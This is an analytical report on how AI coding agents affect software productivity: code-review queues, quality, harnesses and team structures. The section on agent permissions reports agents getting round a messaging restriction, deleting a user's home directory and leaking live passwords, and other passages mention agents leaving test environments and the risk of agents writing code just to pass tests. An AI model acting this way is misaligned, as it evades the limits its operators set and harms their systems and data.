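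The new apps could be valuable even though total usage is flat, because someone might switch from an app she tolerates to one that suits her much better. Demirer and colleagues argue that if this were common, more of the new apps would pass even their low threshold for an audience. That is a reasonable argument against large gains from better choice, but it doesn't cover software made for very small groups, such as Ashworth's lighting-design application, which has an audience of three and would count as a failure in any app store.

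The GitHub study has the same problem because it covers only public projects. Microsoft's internal data from November 2025 show that about three-quarters of the people who used GitHub's unattended agent used it only in private projects. Among the users the economists could identify, 73% of agent use was in public projects, so the study probably gives a fair picture of those people. It provides little evidence about the others, many of whom presumably work on company software.

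Business software may also have different bottlenecks. A firm that builds a better invoicing system for its own staff doesn't need to attract users, because it can replace the old one. But several departments may need to approve connecting the system to the firm's accounts, and GitHub releases and app-store ratings wouldn't measure how long that takes.

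## Code review and testing as the limiting stages

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analyses 300 million work events recorded inside 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The records come from Jellyfish, whose software tracks what engineering teams do, and include code changes, meetings and entries in Jira, where teams list tasks and mark them as finished.

Firms took up AI tools at different times, so the two economists could compare early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all. Before buying a tool, a firm usually needs security and legal approval and runs a small pilot. The time this takes varies a lot, probably for reasons that have little to do with how fast the firm's output was about to grow. The comparison would still be misleading if the firms that hurried their approvals were also reorganising their engineering.

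After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Earlier AI assistants had raised them by 12%, 9% and 5%, though only the 9% gain in commits was statistically significant. All these gains are much smaller than those for individual adopters on GitHub, partly because a firm counts as an adopter even if many of its engineers hardly use the tool.

The amount of finished work did not clearly rise. After adopting agents, firms did not complete significantly more Jira tasks, which count as resolved once their code is in use, or "epics", the groups of tasks that make up a whole feature or project. The estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. The tasks did not get bigger either, judging by a machine-learning estimate of how long each would take an engineer. There was also no significant fall in engineering staff that might have hidden a productivity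 gain.

An increase of up to 12% is still possible and would be worthwhile. Demirer and colleagues fitted a formula to GitHub data that predicts about 11% more releases from 23% more pull requests, just within that limit. The two studies therefore agree better than their headline figures suggest.

For agents, Chen and Stratton attribute the missing output to code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. In their model, AI affects both the quality and the quantity of the code that reaches reviewers. Quality matters because changes that fail have to be reviewed again. If 30% of changes failed each review, for example, 100 changes would need about 143 reviews. If agents raised the number of changes to 123 and the failure rate to 40%, reviewers would have to do 205 reviews, or 43% more. If better code from agents instead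 lowered the failure rate to 20%, the same 123 changes would need about 154 reviews.

Reviews could also grow longer and attract more comments without a bottleneck. In its account of an earlier version of the paper, Jellyfish suggested that engineers may spend some of the time they save on more thorough reviews, more testing or old faults. But reviewers with plenty of time would probably examine a larger share of the code, and at the company with the most detailed records they examined a smaller share.

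### Why queues grow so quickly

A team of reviewers can handle 10 changes a day, and 8 arrive on an average day. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from submission to the end of the review is

time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

That gives 1/(10 − 8), or half a day. If arrivals rise by a fifth, to 9.6 a day, the average becomes 1/(10 − 9.6), or two and a half days.

| Changes arriving per day | Average time in review | Average number of open changes |
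|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.6 | 2.5 days | 24 |
| 9.8 | 5 days | 49 |
| 10 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

The delay occurs because the team has less spare capacity. When 8 changes arrive each day, a team that can review 10 has time for two extra reviews, so it clears a backlog of six in three days. When 9.6 arrive each day, clearing the same backlog takes 15 days, and another busy morning will probably add to it before then.

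Slower reviews have the same effect as more arrivals. If each review takes 10% longer, the team's capacity falls to about 9.1 a day. The average time then rises from 0.5 to 0.9 days at 8 arrivals a day, and at 9.6 the team never catches up.

The formula assumes that changes arrive at random, that most reviews are short and a few are very long, and that the reviewers work as one team through a single queue in order. It gives a long-run average. At 9.6 arrivals a day, the queue would take months to reach 24 changes, so a team could take on too much work and not notice for months. Steadier arrivals would shorten the delays, while agents that submit changes in batches would lengthen them. The exact numbers depend on these assumptions, but delays rise steeply near full capacity in almost any queue with irregular work.

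Data from CircleCI, which sells automated testing, suggest that unfinished work has been building up. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), from the company's newsletter, reports that the number of active automated test runs rose 40% on developers' separate branches between the first quarter of 2026 and August, but only 17% on main code. Agents may run the tests many times before they finish one change, so the gap doesn't directly measure how many changes are waiting. The tests themselves seem to be less of a problem than at the start of the year, since the success rate on main code has recovered from a five-year low and teams are fixing failures sooner.

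### What reviewers do when they can't keep up

Teams don't usually let a queue grow indefinitely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had doubled. Reviewers who were already using more than half of their reviewing time could not have handled this load at their old pace.

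The company gave much of its code review to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People also commented less often when they did review. The share of pull requests that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many without comment as before.

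The delays followed the pattern you would expect from an overloaded queue. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of changes took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge, and that threshold fell in 2026. For changes that received a written human comment, the threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rise. The company therefore became faster overall by letting more changes skip careful review, which remained slow.

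AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew 9% more comments but needed no more rounds of revision. This differs from Chen and Stratton's finding that more changes came back for revision. It fits better with reviewers being busy than with the code being bad.

He and colleagues also have evidence on late 2025. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose to about 90%, most steeply after Opus 4.5 came out. But developers who used AI did not pull further ahead of those who didn't after that release. The comparison is imprecise because few people still worked without AI, and it can't detect a benefit that reached everyone at once. Overall, the data are stronger evidence that developers changed how they worked than that their output jumped.

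A study of open-source projects casts some doubt on whether agents cause hastier reviews. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) compared 669 developers in projects with agents to 228 in projects without them. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups. Developers who worked with agents did slightly more testing and their pull request descriptions became 77% longer, so they don't seem to have become generally careless.

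Part of the disagreement with Chen and Stratton may come from how people work on open-source projects. Researchers at Rochester Institute of Technology examined 25,264 pull requests by agents from mid-2025. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports that in 78.9% of cases, one developer read, fixed and merged the agent's code. That developer didn't have to wait for a colleague, whereas at a company a second person usually has to approve the change.

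Review times also vary a lot between agents. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) reports that accepted pull requests from GitHub's Copilot agent took 17.2 hours to review, compared with 3.9 hours for people's, while Codex's took about a tenth as long as people's. Codex's reviews may have been shorter because its users checked the work before opening the pull request. Awan's comparison projects may also have used AI, because developers can use it to review code or commit its work under their own names. If AI made reviews more permissive everywhere, comparing the two groups would not reveal it.

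### Code quality and failures

More faults may reach users when reviewers look less closely, but the evidence is mixed. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared open-source projects before and after their first pull request from an agent, with similar projects as controls. It used SonarQube, which scans code for likely faults and scores how hard its logic is to follow. Warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%.

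Projects with no earlier sign of AI tools at least produced more code, with 36% more commits and 77% more lines added. Projects that already used AI code editors gained almost no speed, yet their code complexity rose by 43%. Complex code isn't necessarily faulty, but people and agents will both have to work with it later, so changes made quickly now can slow down future work.

The evidence that agents caused these increases is weaker than the percentages suggest. In the projects with earlier AI use, complexity was already significantly higher two months before the first agent pull request. The rise in warnings in that group of only 117 projects was not statistically significant. Most of the projects adopted agents between April and July 2025, before the models that programmers credit with the late-2025 change, and newer models may write tidier code.

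DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, found in *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) that AI adoption went with faster but less stable delivery, meaning that more changes failed in use or needed urgent repair. The finding is based on survey answers. As RedMonk (2025) quotes it, of two otherwise similar people, the one with higher AI adoption "will report" more instability. People who use AI heavily might also work on riskier projects or notice failures more.

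DORA took up the question again in a May 2026 report on the financial return from AI. According to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), the report's model raises the share of changes that cause a failure from 5% to 6% after adoption. If a team also delivered faster, going from 100 changes a month to 125, its monthly failures would rise from 5 to 7.5, an increase of 50%.

The same account also reports that monthly incidents rose by nearly 60% and incidents per pull request by 242%. These figures can't both be based on the same totals, because the number of pull requests would then have fallen by more than half while teams were supposedly completing more work. The second figure may be an average across teams, which a few small teams can skew. The modest increase in the failure rate is easier to believe.

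At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and engineers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But teams undo a change only after someone notices a problem, and these measures miss slow damage to the code. The company also gave its engineers unlimited AI budgets and had many new projects, so older firms may do worse.

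### Handing reviews to AI

AI review is the quickest way to add review capacity, and it is already common, as GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* indicates. Atlassian reports that the AI reviewer in its Rovo Dev product cut the time pull requests took by 30.8%. This is a vendor's figure for its own product, and it measures only speed, which would also improve if the reviewer approved everything.

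An AI reviewer can find a missing permission check or an error that the code ignores, and it can compare the code with its description. It usually can't find out what the team agreed in a meeting. It may also miss the same faults as the agent that wrote the code. If an AI reviewer and a person each catch 70 of 100 faults and their misses are unrelated, about 9 faults get past both. If they miss the same 30, the second review catches nothing new. Two copies of one model are probably closer to the second case. Researchers could test this by planting known faults.

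Human review also teaches teammates how the code works, a benefit that He and colleagues mention but that reverts don't measure. A team that relies on AI reviews may discover years later that nobody understands its billing system.

Ronacher, the developer who polled programmers about their use of AI, argues that pull-request review "cannot really be automated". He wants the machine to criticise its code while writing it, so that people see only work that has already passed harsh review. He also describes a blunter option used by the open-source project Pi, which automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't yet trust and sometimes stops taking outside contributions altogether. In the queue example, cutting arrivals from 9.6 to 8 a day brings the average time back to half a day, but some of the rejected changes would have been good.

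### Smaller changes and lighter checks

Small changes are easier for reviewers to understand and less disruptive to undo. DORA's 2025 survey linked small batches to less friction and better products, according to Sev (2026) in *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*. Agents seem to push teams toward larger changes. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

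Splitting changes into smaller ones shortens review times only if it adds little extra work. If each of the 9.6 daily changes is split in half, 19.2 arrive each day. If each half takes half as long to review as the original, the team can handle 20 a day, and the average time in review falls from 2.5 days to 1.25. But if reading the background makes each half take 55% as long as the original, the team can handle only about 18 a day, and the queue keeps growing. Small changes also make faults in the overall design harder to see, since each piece can look fine separately.

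Teams can also match the amount of review to a change's risk. *Agentic Code Review* argues that the right amount depends almost entirely on the change's "blast radius", meaning how much damage a mistake could do. A new colour on an internal page might need only automatic checks, while a change to payments might need two experienced reviewers. If three in ten changes could safely skip human review, the team in the example would receive 6.7 a day instead of 9.6 and finish each in about a third of a day. The real saving would be smaller, because low-risk changes tend to be quick to review.

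The company in He and colleagues' study began approving some changes automatically towards the end of the study period, and its overall delays fell. Its rate of reverts stayed stable, which is mildly encouraging, but the study doesn't test whether the company chose the right changes to approve automatically. The size of a change is a poor guide to its risk, since altering one line in a permissions file can expose every customer's data.

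### Tests and proofs

Automated tests can check every change consistently. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify changed its testing, its monitoring of live systems and its capacity to roll back bad releases after AI helped it more than double the number of changes it merged each month. Monitoring and rollback reduce the harm from faults that reviewers and tests miss.

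Cynthia, Das and Roy found in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) that a project's occasional contributors were more likely than its core developers to merge agents' code without running the automatic checks. Agents can also spread bad tests. Viktor Farcic points out on DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) that an agent copies the habits it finds in a project, so a project whose tests fail at random will get more tests like them.

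Even a good test covers only the cases that somebody thought of. For the invoice export, a test might confirm that one customer's file contains her five invoices and nobody else's, but it can't rule out a leak for a customer with an unusual account. Code that passes its tests may also be unfit to merge, as the maintainers in METR's study often found.

A machine-checked proof can cover every case within stated limits. A programmer or an AI writes the required property in a formal language, along with a proof that the code has it. A separate program then checks each step. People don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, but they do have to trust the checker and agree that the property is the one they need.

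Formally proving software correct used to be far too expensive for ordinary projects. Proving the core of the operating system seL4 correct took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. These guarantees can be narrow. For one library, which concerns RISC-V computer chips, the proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or show that the library computes the right answers.

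### Checking that it was the right thing to build

You could, in principle, prove that the invoice export never includes another customer's data, but you can't prove whether it should include cancelled invoices, because that depends on what customers want. A correct program can therefore still implement the wrong decision, and an AI reviewer given only the written request will approve it.

InfoQ (2026) describes Stern's "grey box" approach to this problem. People stop reading every line, which is impossible when agents produce thousands an hour, but remain responsible for specifying what the software should do and verifying the result. This saves the most reviewing time when the desired behaviour is easy to state and check. For a new product, people often learn what they want only by using an early version, so the team still has to give one to customers and wait for feedback. DORA's 2025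 survey gives some support for this focus on customers. In Sev's summary, AI adoption improved performance on teams with a strong focus on their users and harmed it on teams without one.

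## Connecting agents to a company's code, tools and rules

Suppose the app that needs an invoice export runs on a company's 15-year-old billing system. An agent has to work with the database, libraries and file layout the company already uses, whereas on a new project it could choose its own. Some of the company's components exist nowhere else and weren't in the model's training data.

In *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026), Liu, Guan and colleagues gave agents 43 requests from mature projects at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company where some of the researchers work. The median request had taken 1,465 lines of changes across 15 files. The best model, GPT-5.6-Sol, scored 78 out of 100 on average but fully delivered only six of the requests, or 14%. *SWE-Bench Mobile* (2026) reports a similar best result of 12% on the code of a large commercial mobile app.

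Full delivery is a strict standard. Each Alibaba request had about 17 criteria, and an agent with a 95% chance of meeting each one would meet all 17 only 42% of the time, if its failures were independent. The agents also worked alone from one written request, whereas Alibaba's developers had completed all 43 requests in conversation with an agent and had added clarifications in 32 of them. The low score is therefore evidence only against leaving an agent to do this kind of work alone.

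The two company codebases in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) average more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 for its open-source projects. But the size of the change hardly affected agents' scores at Alibaba. Agents did worse when more of the criteria were implied rather than stated in the request. They averaged 75 when less than a quarter were implied and 57 when more than half were. Unfinished features and missing connections to the rest of the code, such as an export function that no button calls, accounted for 72% of the lost marks.

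### What the agent needs for one task

To test the invoice export, the agent needs a machine that can run the billing system, with the right version of every component. *EnvAgent* (2026) notes that most coding agents rely on such an environment already existing. Old projects often won't start on a new machine, and *BeyondSWE* (2026) gives the usual reasons, such as packages that are no longer available and system libraries the project never listed. Without a working environment, the agent can still write the export but can't check whether it runs.

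A developer can set up the environment for the agent, but that raises her delegation threshold. If the export would take her 60 minutes by hand and 15 minutes to explain and check, another 20 minutes of setup raises the threshold from 25% to 58%. Large teams have much more reason to automate the setup, because they recover the time sooner. If the automation takes 40 hours to build, the company recovers that time after 120 tasks. A team of 20 developers who each delegate two tasks a day reaches that number in three days, while a developer working alone at the same rate needs 12 weeks.

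The agent also needs the ticket that describes the export and any document that settles whether to include cancelled invoices. Many companies connect agents to such systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for tool connections. The company runs a small server program for its ticket system. This program sends the harness a list of available actions and what each one does, and the harness passes the list to the model. When the model outputs a request for a ticket, the harness forwards it to the program and returns the ticket's text to the model. Without the connection, somebody has to paste in the right documents, or the agent has to guess.

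Some of what the agent needs isn't in any document. For example, the finance department might expect refunds as negative amounts because of an import program that a former employee wrote. Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and surveyed another 80 for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026). One interviewee said that only the original developer could explain why some code was written as it was, and "the model has no way to ask". *PRAXIS* (2026) describes an agent that confidently submitted well-structured code that failed every test. The agent didn't know about an unwritten agreement between two components, and it didn't look for one because it had no sign that anything was missing.

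Agents also need fast tests. An agent that needs ten attempts spends five minutes waiting if each test run takes 30 seconds, and more than three hours if each takes 20 minutes. But more testing doesn't help if the agent has misunderstood the request. In Liu and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6-Sol successfully checked its work after the last edit on 5 of the 43 tasks in a basic harness and on 16 in Codex, yet it fully delivered 14% of the requests in both.

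To run those tests, the agent may need a password for a database. If it can reach the developer's own passwords, it can also expose them. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an agent that couldn't find its configuration file, read all the variables on the computer instead and leaked live passwords. A safer arrangement is to give the agent a separate account that opens only a test database with invented customers.

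Finally, the company has to decide what the agent may do without asking. An instruction such as "never delete files" is weak protection. One person interviewed by Lyu and colleagues described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a way around a restriction on sending messages. In another incident, an agent started several thousand sub-agents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home directory. Of the practitioners surveyed, 81% thought it effective to enforce important limits outside the model's instructions. The harness can refuse a command or wait for a person to approve it, and a sandbox can keep the agent away from live systems even if the harness fails. If damage still occurs, logs of each command and file change let the company work out what happened and undo it.

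### Do instruction files help?

Developers often put a project's conventions in a text file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness gives to the model at the start of a task. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help, using 138 tasks from 12 open-source projects and models from late 2025 such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, while files generated by the agents lowered it by 2%. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The agent-generated files also raised costs by over 20%.

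The agents did follow the instructions, and some of the extra cost came from more testing and exploration. General project overviews didn't help, probably because agents can navigate the code themselves. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only what the agent couldn't learn from the existing documentation, such as unusual conventions. Their results may understate the value of such rules, because they judged the changes only by tests.

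Liu and colleagues found a similar result on company code. Adding three kinds of background material for 28 of the Alibaba tasks changed the average score by between −1.5 and +0.7 points. With so few tasks, they could have missed a modest benefit, but they found no sign of a large one.

DesignVerse, a Romanian company that sells a system for giving agents company context, reports a much larger effect. *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code* (Constantin, 2026) says the company tested agents on 15 private codebases that were 15 to 20 years old, most of them in Ada, C++ or COBOL. Two popular agents used the firm's own components where they should have on 55% to 59% of tasks, compared with 92% for DesignVerse's system. DesignVerse has a commercial interest in this result, and its system also ran on a different model, so the gap doesn't show how much the company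 context contributed. The agents also had no custom rules, and a short instruction file might have closed some of the gap. Still, it is plausible that agents overlook a firm's own components, since a public library can pass the same tests.

Most public projects have done little of this preparation. *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Pérez and Gil-Borrás, 2026) examined 5,435 GitHub projects in which agents had submitted pull requests by July 2025. It looked at what the projects contained in August 2026 and weighted the results to represent all 116,211 such projects. The last column covers projects that more than 100 users had starred, a rough sign of popularity.

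| Preparation found | All projects | Over 100 stars |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file for agents | 16.2% | 51.2% |
| Template for pull requests | 6.5% | 32.5% |
| File assigning reviewers to parts of the code | 3.7% | 22.4% |
| Specifications in a form that software can use | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Record of design decisions | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Any of these | 21.7% | 65.3% |

Many of the projects are personal experiments that may need no preparation. Templates and reviewer lists are older than coding agents, so the last row overstates how many projects prepared specifically for agents. Díaz and colleagues think early users of agents are probably better prepared than average, though their search would have missed files with unusual names. Private company code, where preparation probably matters most, isn't in the sample.

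The dates suggest that projects often prepared for agents after starting to use them. In the popular projects, only 26% of the agents' pull requests went to projects that already had an instruction file. By August 2026, 56% of those pull requests were in projects that had one.

Díaz and colleagues also read the instruction files of 150 projects. Nearly all the files described how the project was organised and set at least one rule. Far fewer gave the reasons behind decisions or separated what the agent could do alone from what needed approval. Only 5% to 20%, depending on the projects' popularity, specified when the agent should stop and ask a person.

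### How Stripe and Alibaba prepared

The payments company Stripe has hundreds of millions of lines of code, written mostly in an uncommon variety of Ruby and using many in-house libraries. Stripe's *Minions*, a two-part account from February 2026, describes unattended agents that write more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week. People review the pull requests but write none of the code.

An engineer at Stripe usually starts an agent from a discussion in the chat program Slack. The agent gets its own cloud machine within ten seconds, with Stripe's code and services already loaded. The machine has no access to live services or real customer data, so the agent can work without asking permission for each command. Stripe has connected nearly 500 tools through MCP, but gives each agent only a small selection. It also attaches most rules to particular folders, because loading every rule at once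 would leave the model little room for the task.

At Stripe, ordinary code rather than the model always runs the style checks, which take less than five seconds, and submits the changes. Stripe then runs the relevant tests from a collection of more than three million. If some fail and have no automatic fix, the agent gets one more attempt before an engineer takes over, because Stripe thinks further attempts wouldn't be worthwhile. A web page shows engineers what the agent did and decided.

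Stripe already had the quick machines and most of the tests. It had built the machines for its engineers long before it had coding agents, and the machines' isolation also suited agents. A company without this groundwork would have far more to build. The 1,300 pull requests are hard to interpret, because Stripe doesn't give their size, the number of failed attempts or the total its engineers merge. Some are small jobs, such as repairing unreliable tests.

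Alibaba's engineers used the 43 requests to find faults in their own harness. In one case, an agent hadn't connected its new code properly because it never opened the file it needed. The harness had been loading all the background information at once. The engineers changed it to supply information about the business area, the module and the interface when the agent reached the relevant stage, without increasing the total amount. The average score rose from 59.4 to 63.0 over three versions of the harness, all using Claude Opus 4.5.

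The newer Opus 4.8 scored 61.7 in a basic harness, so tuning the harness may have raised the score about as much as switching to a newer model would. But these differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, and the engineers tuned the harness on the same tasks they used to score it. Alibaba also reports that its average time to deliver a requirement fell from 30 days to 14 between February and August. There was no comparison group, and a gain of under four points on the benchmark seems too small to explain that fall.

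### Getting approval

Before any of this, a firm has to give the agent access to its systems, usually after the security review, legal approval and pilot that Chen and Stratton describe. Reviewers need to know where the company's code will go, which account the agent will use and who can read its logs. A pilot on a small, separate project may go well and still leave reviewers without these answers for the billing system. Each new connection can also need its own approval, since an agent that reads tickets poses a different risk from one that can query customer records.

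Firms can also narrow access later. *Who in your business should have an AI coding agent?* (Heaton, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Goldman Sachs restricted Claude Code and GitHub's coding tools to its engineers in guidance updated in October 2026. Traders and bankers had been using the tools to monitor clients' trading and to model positions. The bank said it considers productivity and risk management in such decisions, and didn't link this one to any incident. After AI developers disclosed in 2026 that agents had left test environments and entered outside systems, TechTarget advised firms to limit agents' autonomy in *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). Such advice doesn't show that firms bought fewer agents.

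Approvals also limit how quickly finished work reaches customers. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes how an engineer at the Brazilian bank Itaú built a digital-signature service with several agents in August and September 2025. The engineer's output rose over the nine weeks, but the average lead time stayed between 15 and 20 days. The likely reasons were scheduled acceptance testing, accessibility sign-offs and handovers to other teams, which a faster agent would not shorten. The study covers only one project, and some of the researchers work for the bank.

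### What better models can replace

Some of the preparation only makes up for a model's weaknesses. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described rules and fallback steps that had helped earlier models but held back stronger ones. This fits the finding in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that a year of updates to Claude Code hardly changed how many tasks Opus 5 passed. In contrast, *SWE-Bench Mobile* reports up to a sixfold difference between harnesses running the same model, though this is a gap of at most 10 percentage points because the best result was only 12%.

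Better models can also do more of the setup themselves. Gloaguen and colleagues had an agent build the environments for their benchmark, and in 87% of cases it got at least one of the project's tests to pass. That is a low bar, and the projects were all public. *SetupX* (2026) describes a project that an agent failed to set up even after several attempts, because the components needed exact versions of one another. Inside a company, the agent may also need someone to give it access to a software licence or a private package server.

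A stronger model could only partly make up for knowledge that nobody has written down. It could infer more from old code changes and discussions, and might detect when information was missing, but a colleague would still have to supply answers that weren't recorded anywhere. At Itaú, undocumented agreements between older systems were the most common cause of incomplete specifications, and fixing the resulting code took longer than writing a fuller specification would have.

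Companies still need to limit what agents can access as models improve. Better models may make fewer mistakes, but they could also find more ways around a restriction. Companies already limit what trusted employees can do, partly because anyone can make a mistake or have a password stolen, and both risks apply to agents.

New models also create some work. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said a provider's update could make an agent better or worse even when their own team had changed nothing. A company that depends on an outside model therefore needs to rerun a fixed set of its own tasks after each update, as Alibaba did after each change to its harness.

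## Reorganising teams, and why output can fall before it rises

A company can give its agents fast test machines and the right permissions without changing how it organises its developers. Many companies have tried new arrangements since late 2025, but few seem to have settled on one. *State of Development 2026* (2026), a survey of 550 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and UK by the software company Temporal, concluded that people were working out how to use agents "mostly alone and often guessing".

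### One developer, several agents

The simplest change is for a developer to run several agents at once. She splits the work into tasks, gives each agent one and moves between them as they finish. She still decides what to build and checks every result. Adam Tornhill, whom Fowler quotes, stopped writing code in late 2025 after almost four decades of programming and has directed agents since.

A developer's attention limits how many agents she can use. Suppose an agent works for 40 minutes on each task and then needs 15 minutes of her time for checking and new instructions. Each cycle takes 55 minutes, so she can keep 55/15, or about 3.7, agents busy. If she also needs ten minutes to get back into each task, the number falls to 2.6. Faster agents wouldn't raise her maximum output. If they took 20 minutes per task and she spent only the original 15, she could keep about 2.3 of them busy and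 would still finish at most four tasks an hour.

If she starts more agents than this, either they wait for her or she checks their work less carefully, as the overloaded reviewers in He et al.'s study seem to have done.

### Specifications and smaller teams

Some teams now treat the written specification as their main product. Someone writes down what the software should do, what is out of scope, which tests it must pass and which files the agent mustn't touch. The agent then writes code until the tests pass, and a person reviews the result. The software company StrongDM went further and released a coding agent as three text files of specifications, with no code. Users are supposed to give the files to their own agent, which builds the program.

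Whoever writes the specification makes most of the decisions, so a mistake in it spreads to the work that follows. McKinsey's *Beyond the copilot*, which reports a second-quarter 2026 survey of 334 product and engineering leaders, warns that a vague requirement can produce plausible but wrong tickets, tests and code before anyone notices. If an agent writes both the tests and the code from the same mistaken sentence, the code will pass the tests despite the mistake.

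Teams are also getting smaller. In organisations where more than a quarter of teams had at least doubled their productivity, McKinsey found that 79% of respondents said their teams had shrunk, and the median team size fell from about ten people to seven. A team of ten has 45 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other and a team of seven has 21, so removing three people eliminates more than half of the pairs.

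One unnamed technology company in McKinsey's article replaced teams of eight to ten with teams of four to six. Product managers decide what to build, developers are responsible for building it, and agents do much of the work in between. McKinsey says capacity roughly doubled and the quality of user stories, which are short descriptions of what a user needs, rose by more than 45%. An AI reviewer trained on the company's own standards scored the quality, so the increase is weak evidence that the software improved. Smaller teams have fewer specialists and fewer people to notice a mistake or cover for an absent colleague.

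### Software that nobody reads

In a "dark factory", people neither write nor read the code. The term comes from Dan Shapiro, who compares this way of working to a robot factory that needs no lights because nobody works inside. In January 2026, Shapiro knew of only a handful of teams doing this, all with fewer than five people (quoted in Willison, 2026).

*How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes a team of three whose software manages users' permissions across several connected services. The three decide what the software should do and set up "scenarios", each describing a user trying to get something done. They often keep these outside the codebase, hidden from the coding agents, so that the agents can't write code just to pass them. Simulated users then work through the scenarios, and a language model judges what share of the attempts would have satisfied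 a real user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team had agents build imitations of Slack, Jira and other services the software connects to.

This can provide far more evidence than one person's checking. After 3,000 satisfactory runs in a row, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than one run in a thousand fails. That holds only if the runs are independent and resemble real use, and the model detects failures. If the imitation of Slack behaves differently from Slack itself, the software can pass every scenario and still fail for customers.

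Willison saw working demonstrations in October 2025, three months after the team formed. The demonstrations show that three people can build a lot this way, but not how often the product fails in use. The team had started because of a Claude model from October 2024, so the November 2025 releases can't be the reason it chose to work this way.

The team also recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models. Willison puts this at $20,000 a month and finds the method much less interesting at that price. Osmani warns in *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (2026) that people who stop reading their software will stop understanding it. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) points out that the law assumes somebody has looked at the work, which nobody does under this method.

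### A one-person team at a bank

Vilas Boas and colleagues studied a more cautious example of a very small team at the bank Itaú, where the project was a digital-signature service for people without an account. The service has four back-end services and one user interface, and it has to work with the bank's older systems and an outside signature provider. The bank had planned the project for four engineers over 18 weeks. One engineer, with eight years' experience and four at the bank, finished it in nine weeks.

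One agent turned the product requirements into short user stories, and another read the project's nine code repositories and drafted specifications. The engineer then divided the coding by how much judgement it needed. The engineer used GitHub Copilot for business rules and anything customers would see, and reviewed each result. The agent Devin wrote the infrastructure and routine connections unattended. The bank's systems blocked code that failed security scans, accessibility checks or tests, and a person tested each feature before release. An accessibility specialist also had to approve each feature, so the "one-person" team relied on other people for some of the checking.

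The engineer accepted 90% of the AI-written code without structural changes. People found one accessibility fault during final testing and none after release, although the study doesn't give the length of the monitoring period. All 113 integration tests passed, but the bank requires that of every feature it releases.

Productivity is harder to judge. The bank uses an AI system to score each story's complexity from its written description. Front-end stories usually score higher than back-end stories that take similar effort, and some set-up work scores nothing. The engineer's hourly output, measured in these points, rose more than fivefold between the first three weeks and the last three, partly because the work shifted from set-up to front-end stories. An agent had also helped to write the descriptions, which might have affected the scores.

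The paper's comparison with earlier projects contains an error. It reports that effort fell from 8.93 hours per point to 2.2 and calls this a 51% reduction, but those figures give 75%. At 2.2 hours per point, the project's 890 points would have taken 1,958 hours, more than the 1,512 hours in the project's nine weeks. Elsewhere the paper gives 2.2 as the number of points per hour, which works out at a plausible 45 hours a week.

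A count of features is easier to interpret. The four-person team had previously delivered four or five features in 12 weeks, so five features would have taken it 12 to 15 weeks. One engineer delivered five in nine weeks, which saves 25% to 40% of the time. The paper reports a 50% saving because it compares with the original plan. Per engineer, output was still five to seven times as many features per week. Vilas Boas and colleagues attribute much of the time saving to fewer handovers, since questions that used to wait days for a meeting took minutes.

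This case shows that the arrangement can work, but not how often it would. The engineer co-wrote the paper, no other team built the same service for comparison, and these features may have been easier than earlier ones. The project also suited a single expert because the bank had settled standards and the engineer knew the business. Vilas Boas and colleagues recommend more people when a team is unsure what to build, is new to the subject or works on systems where mistakes do great damage.

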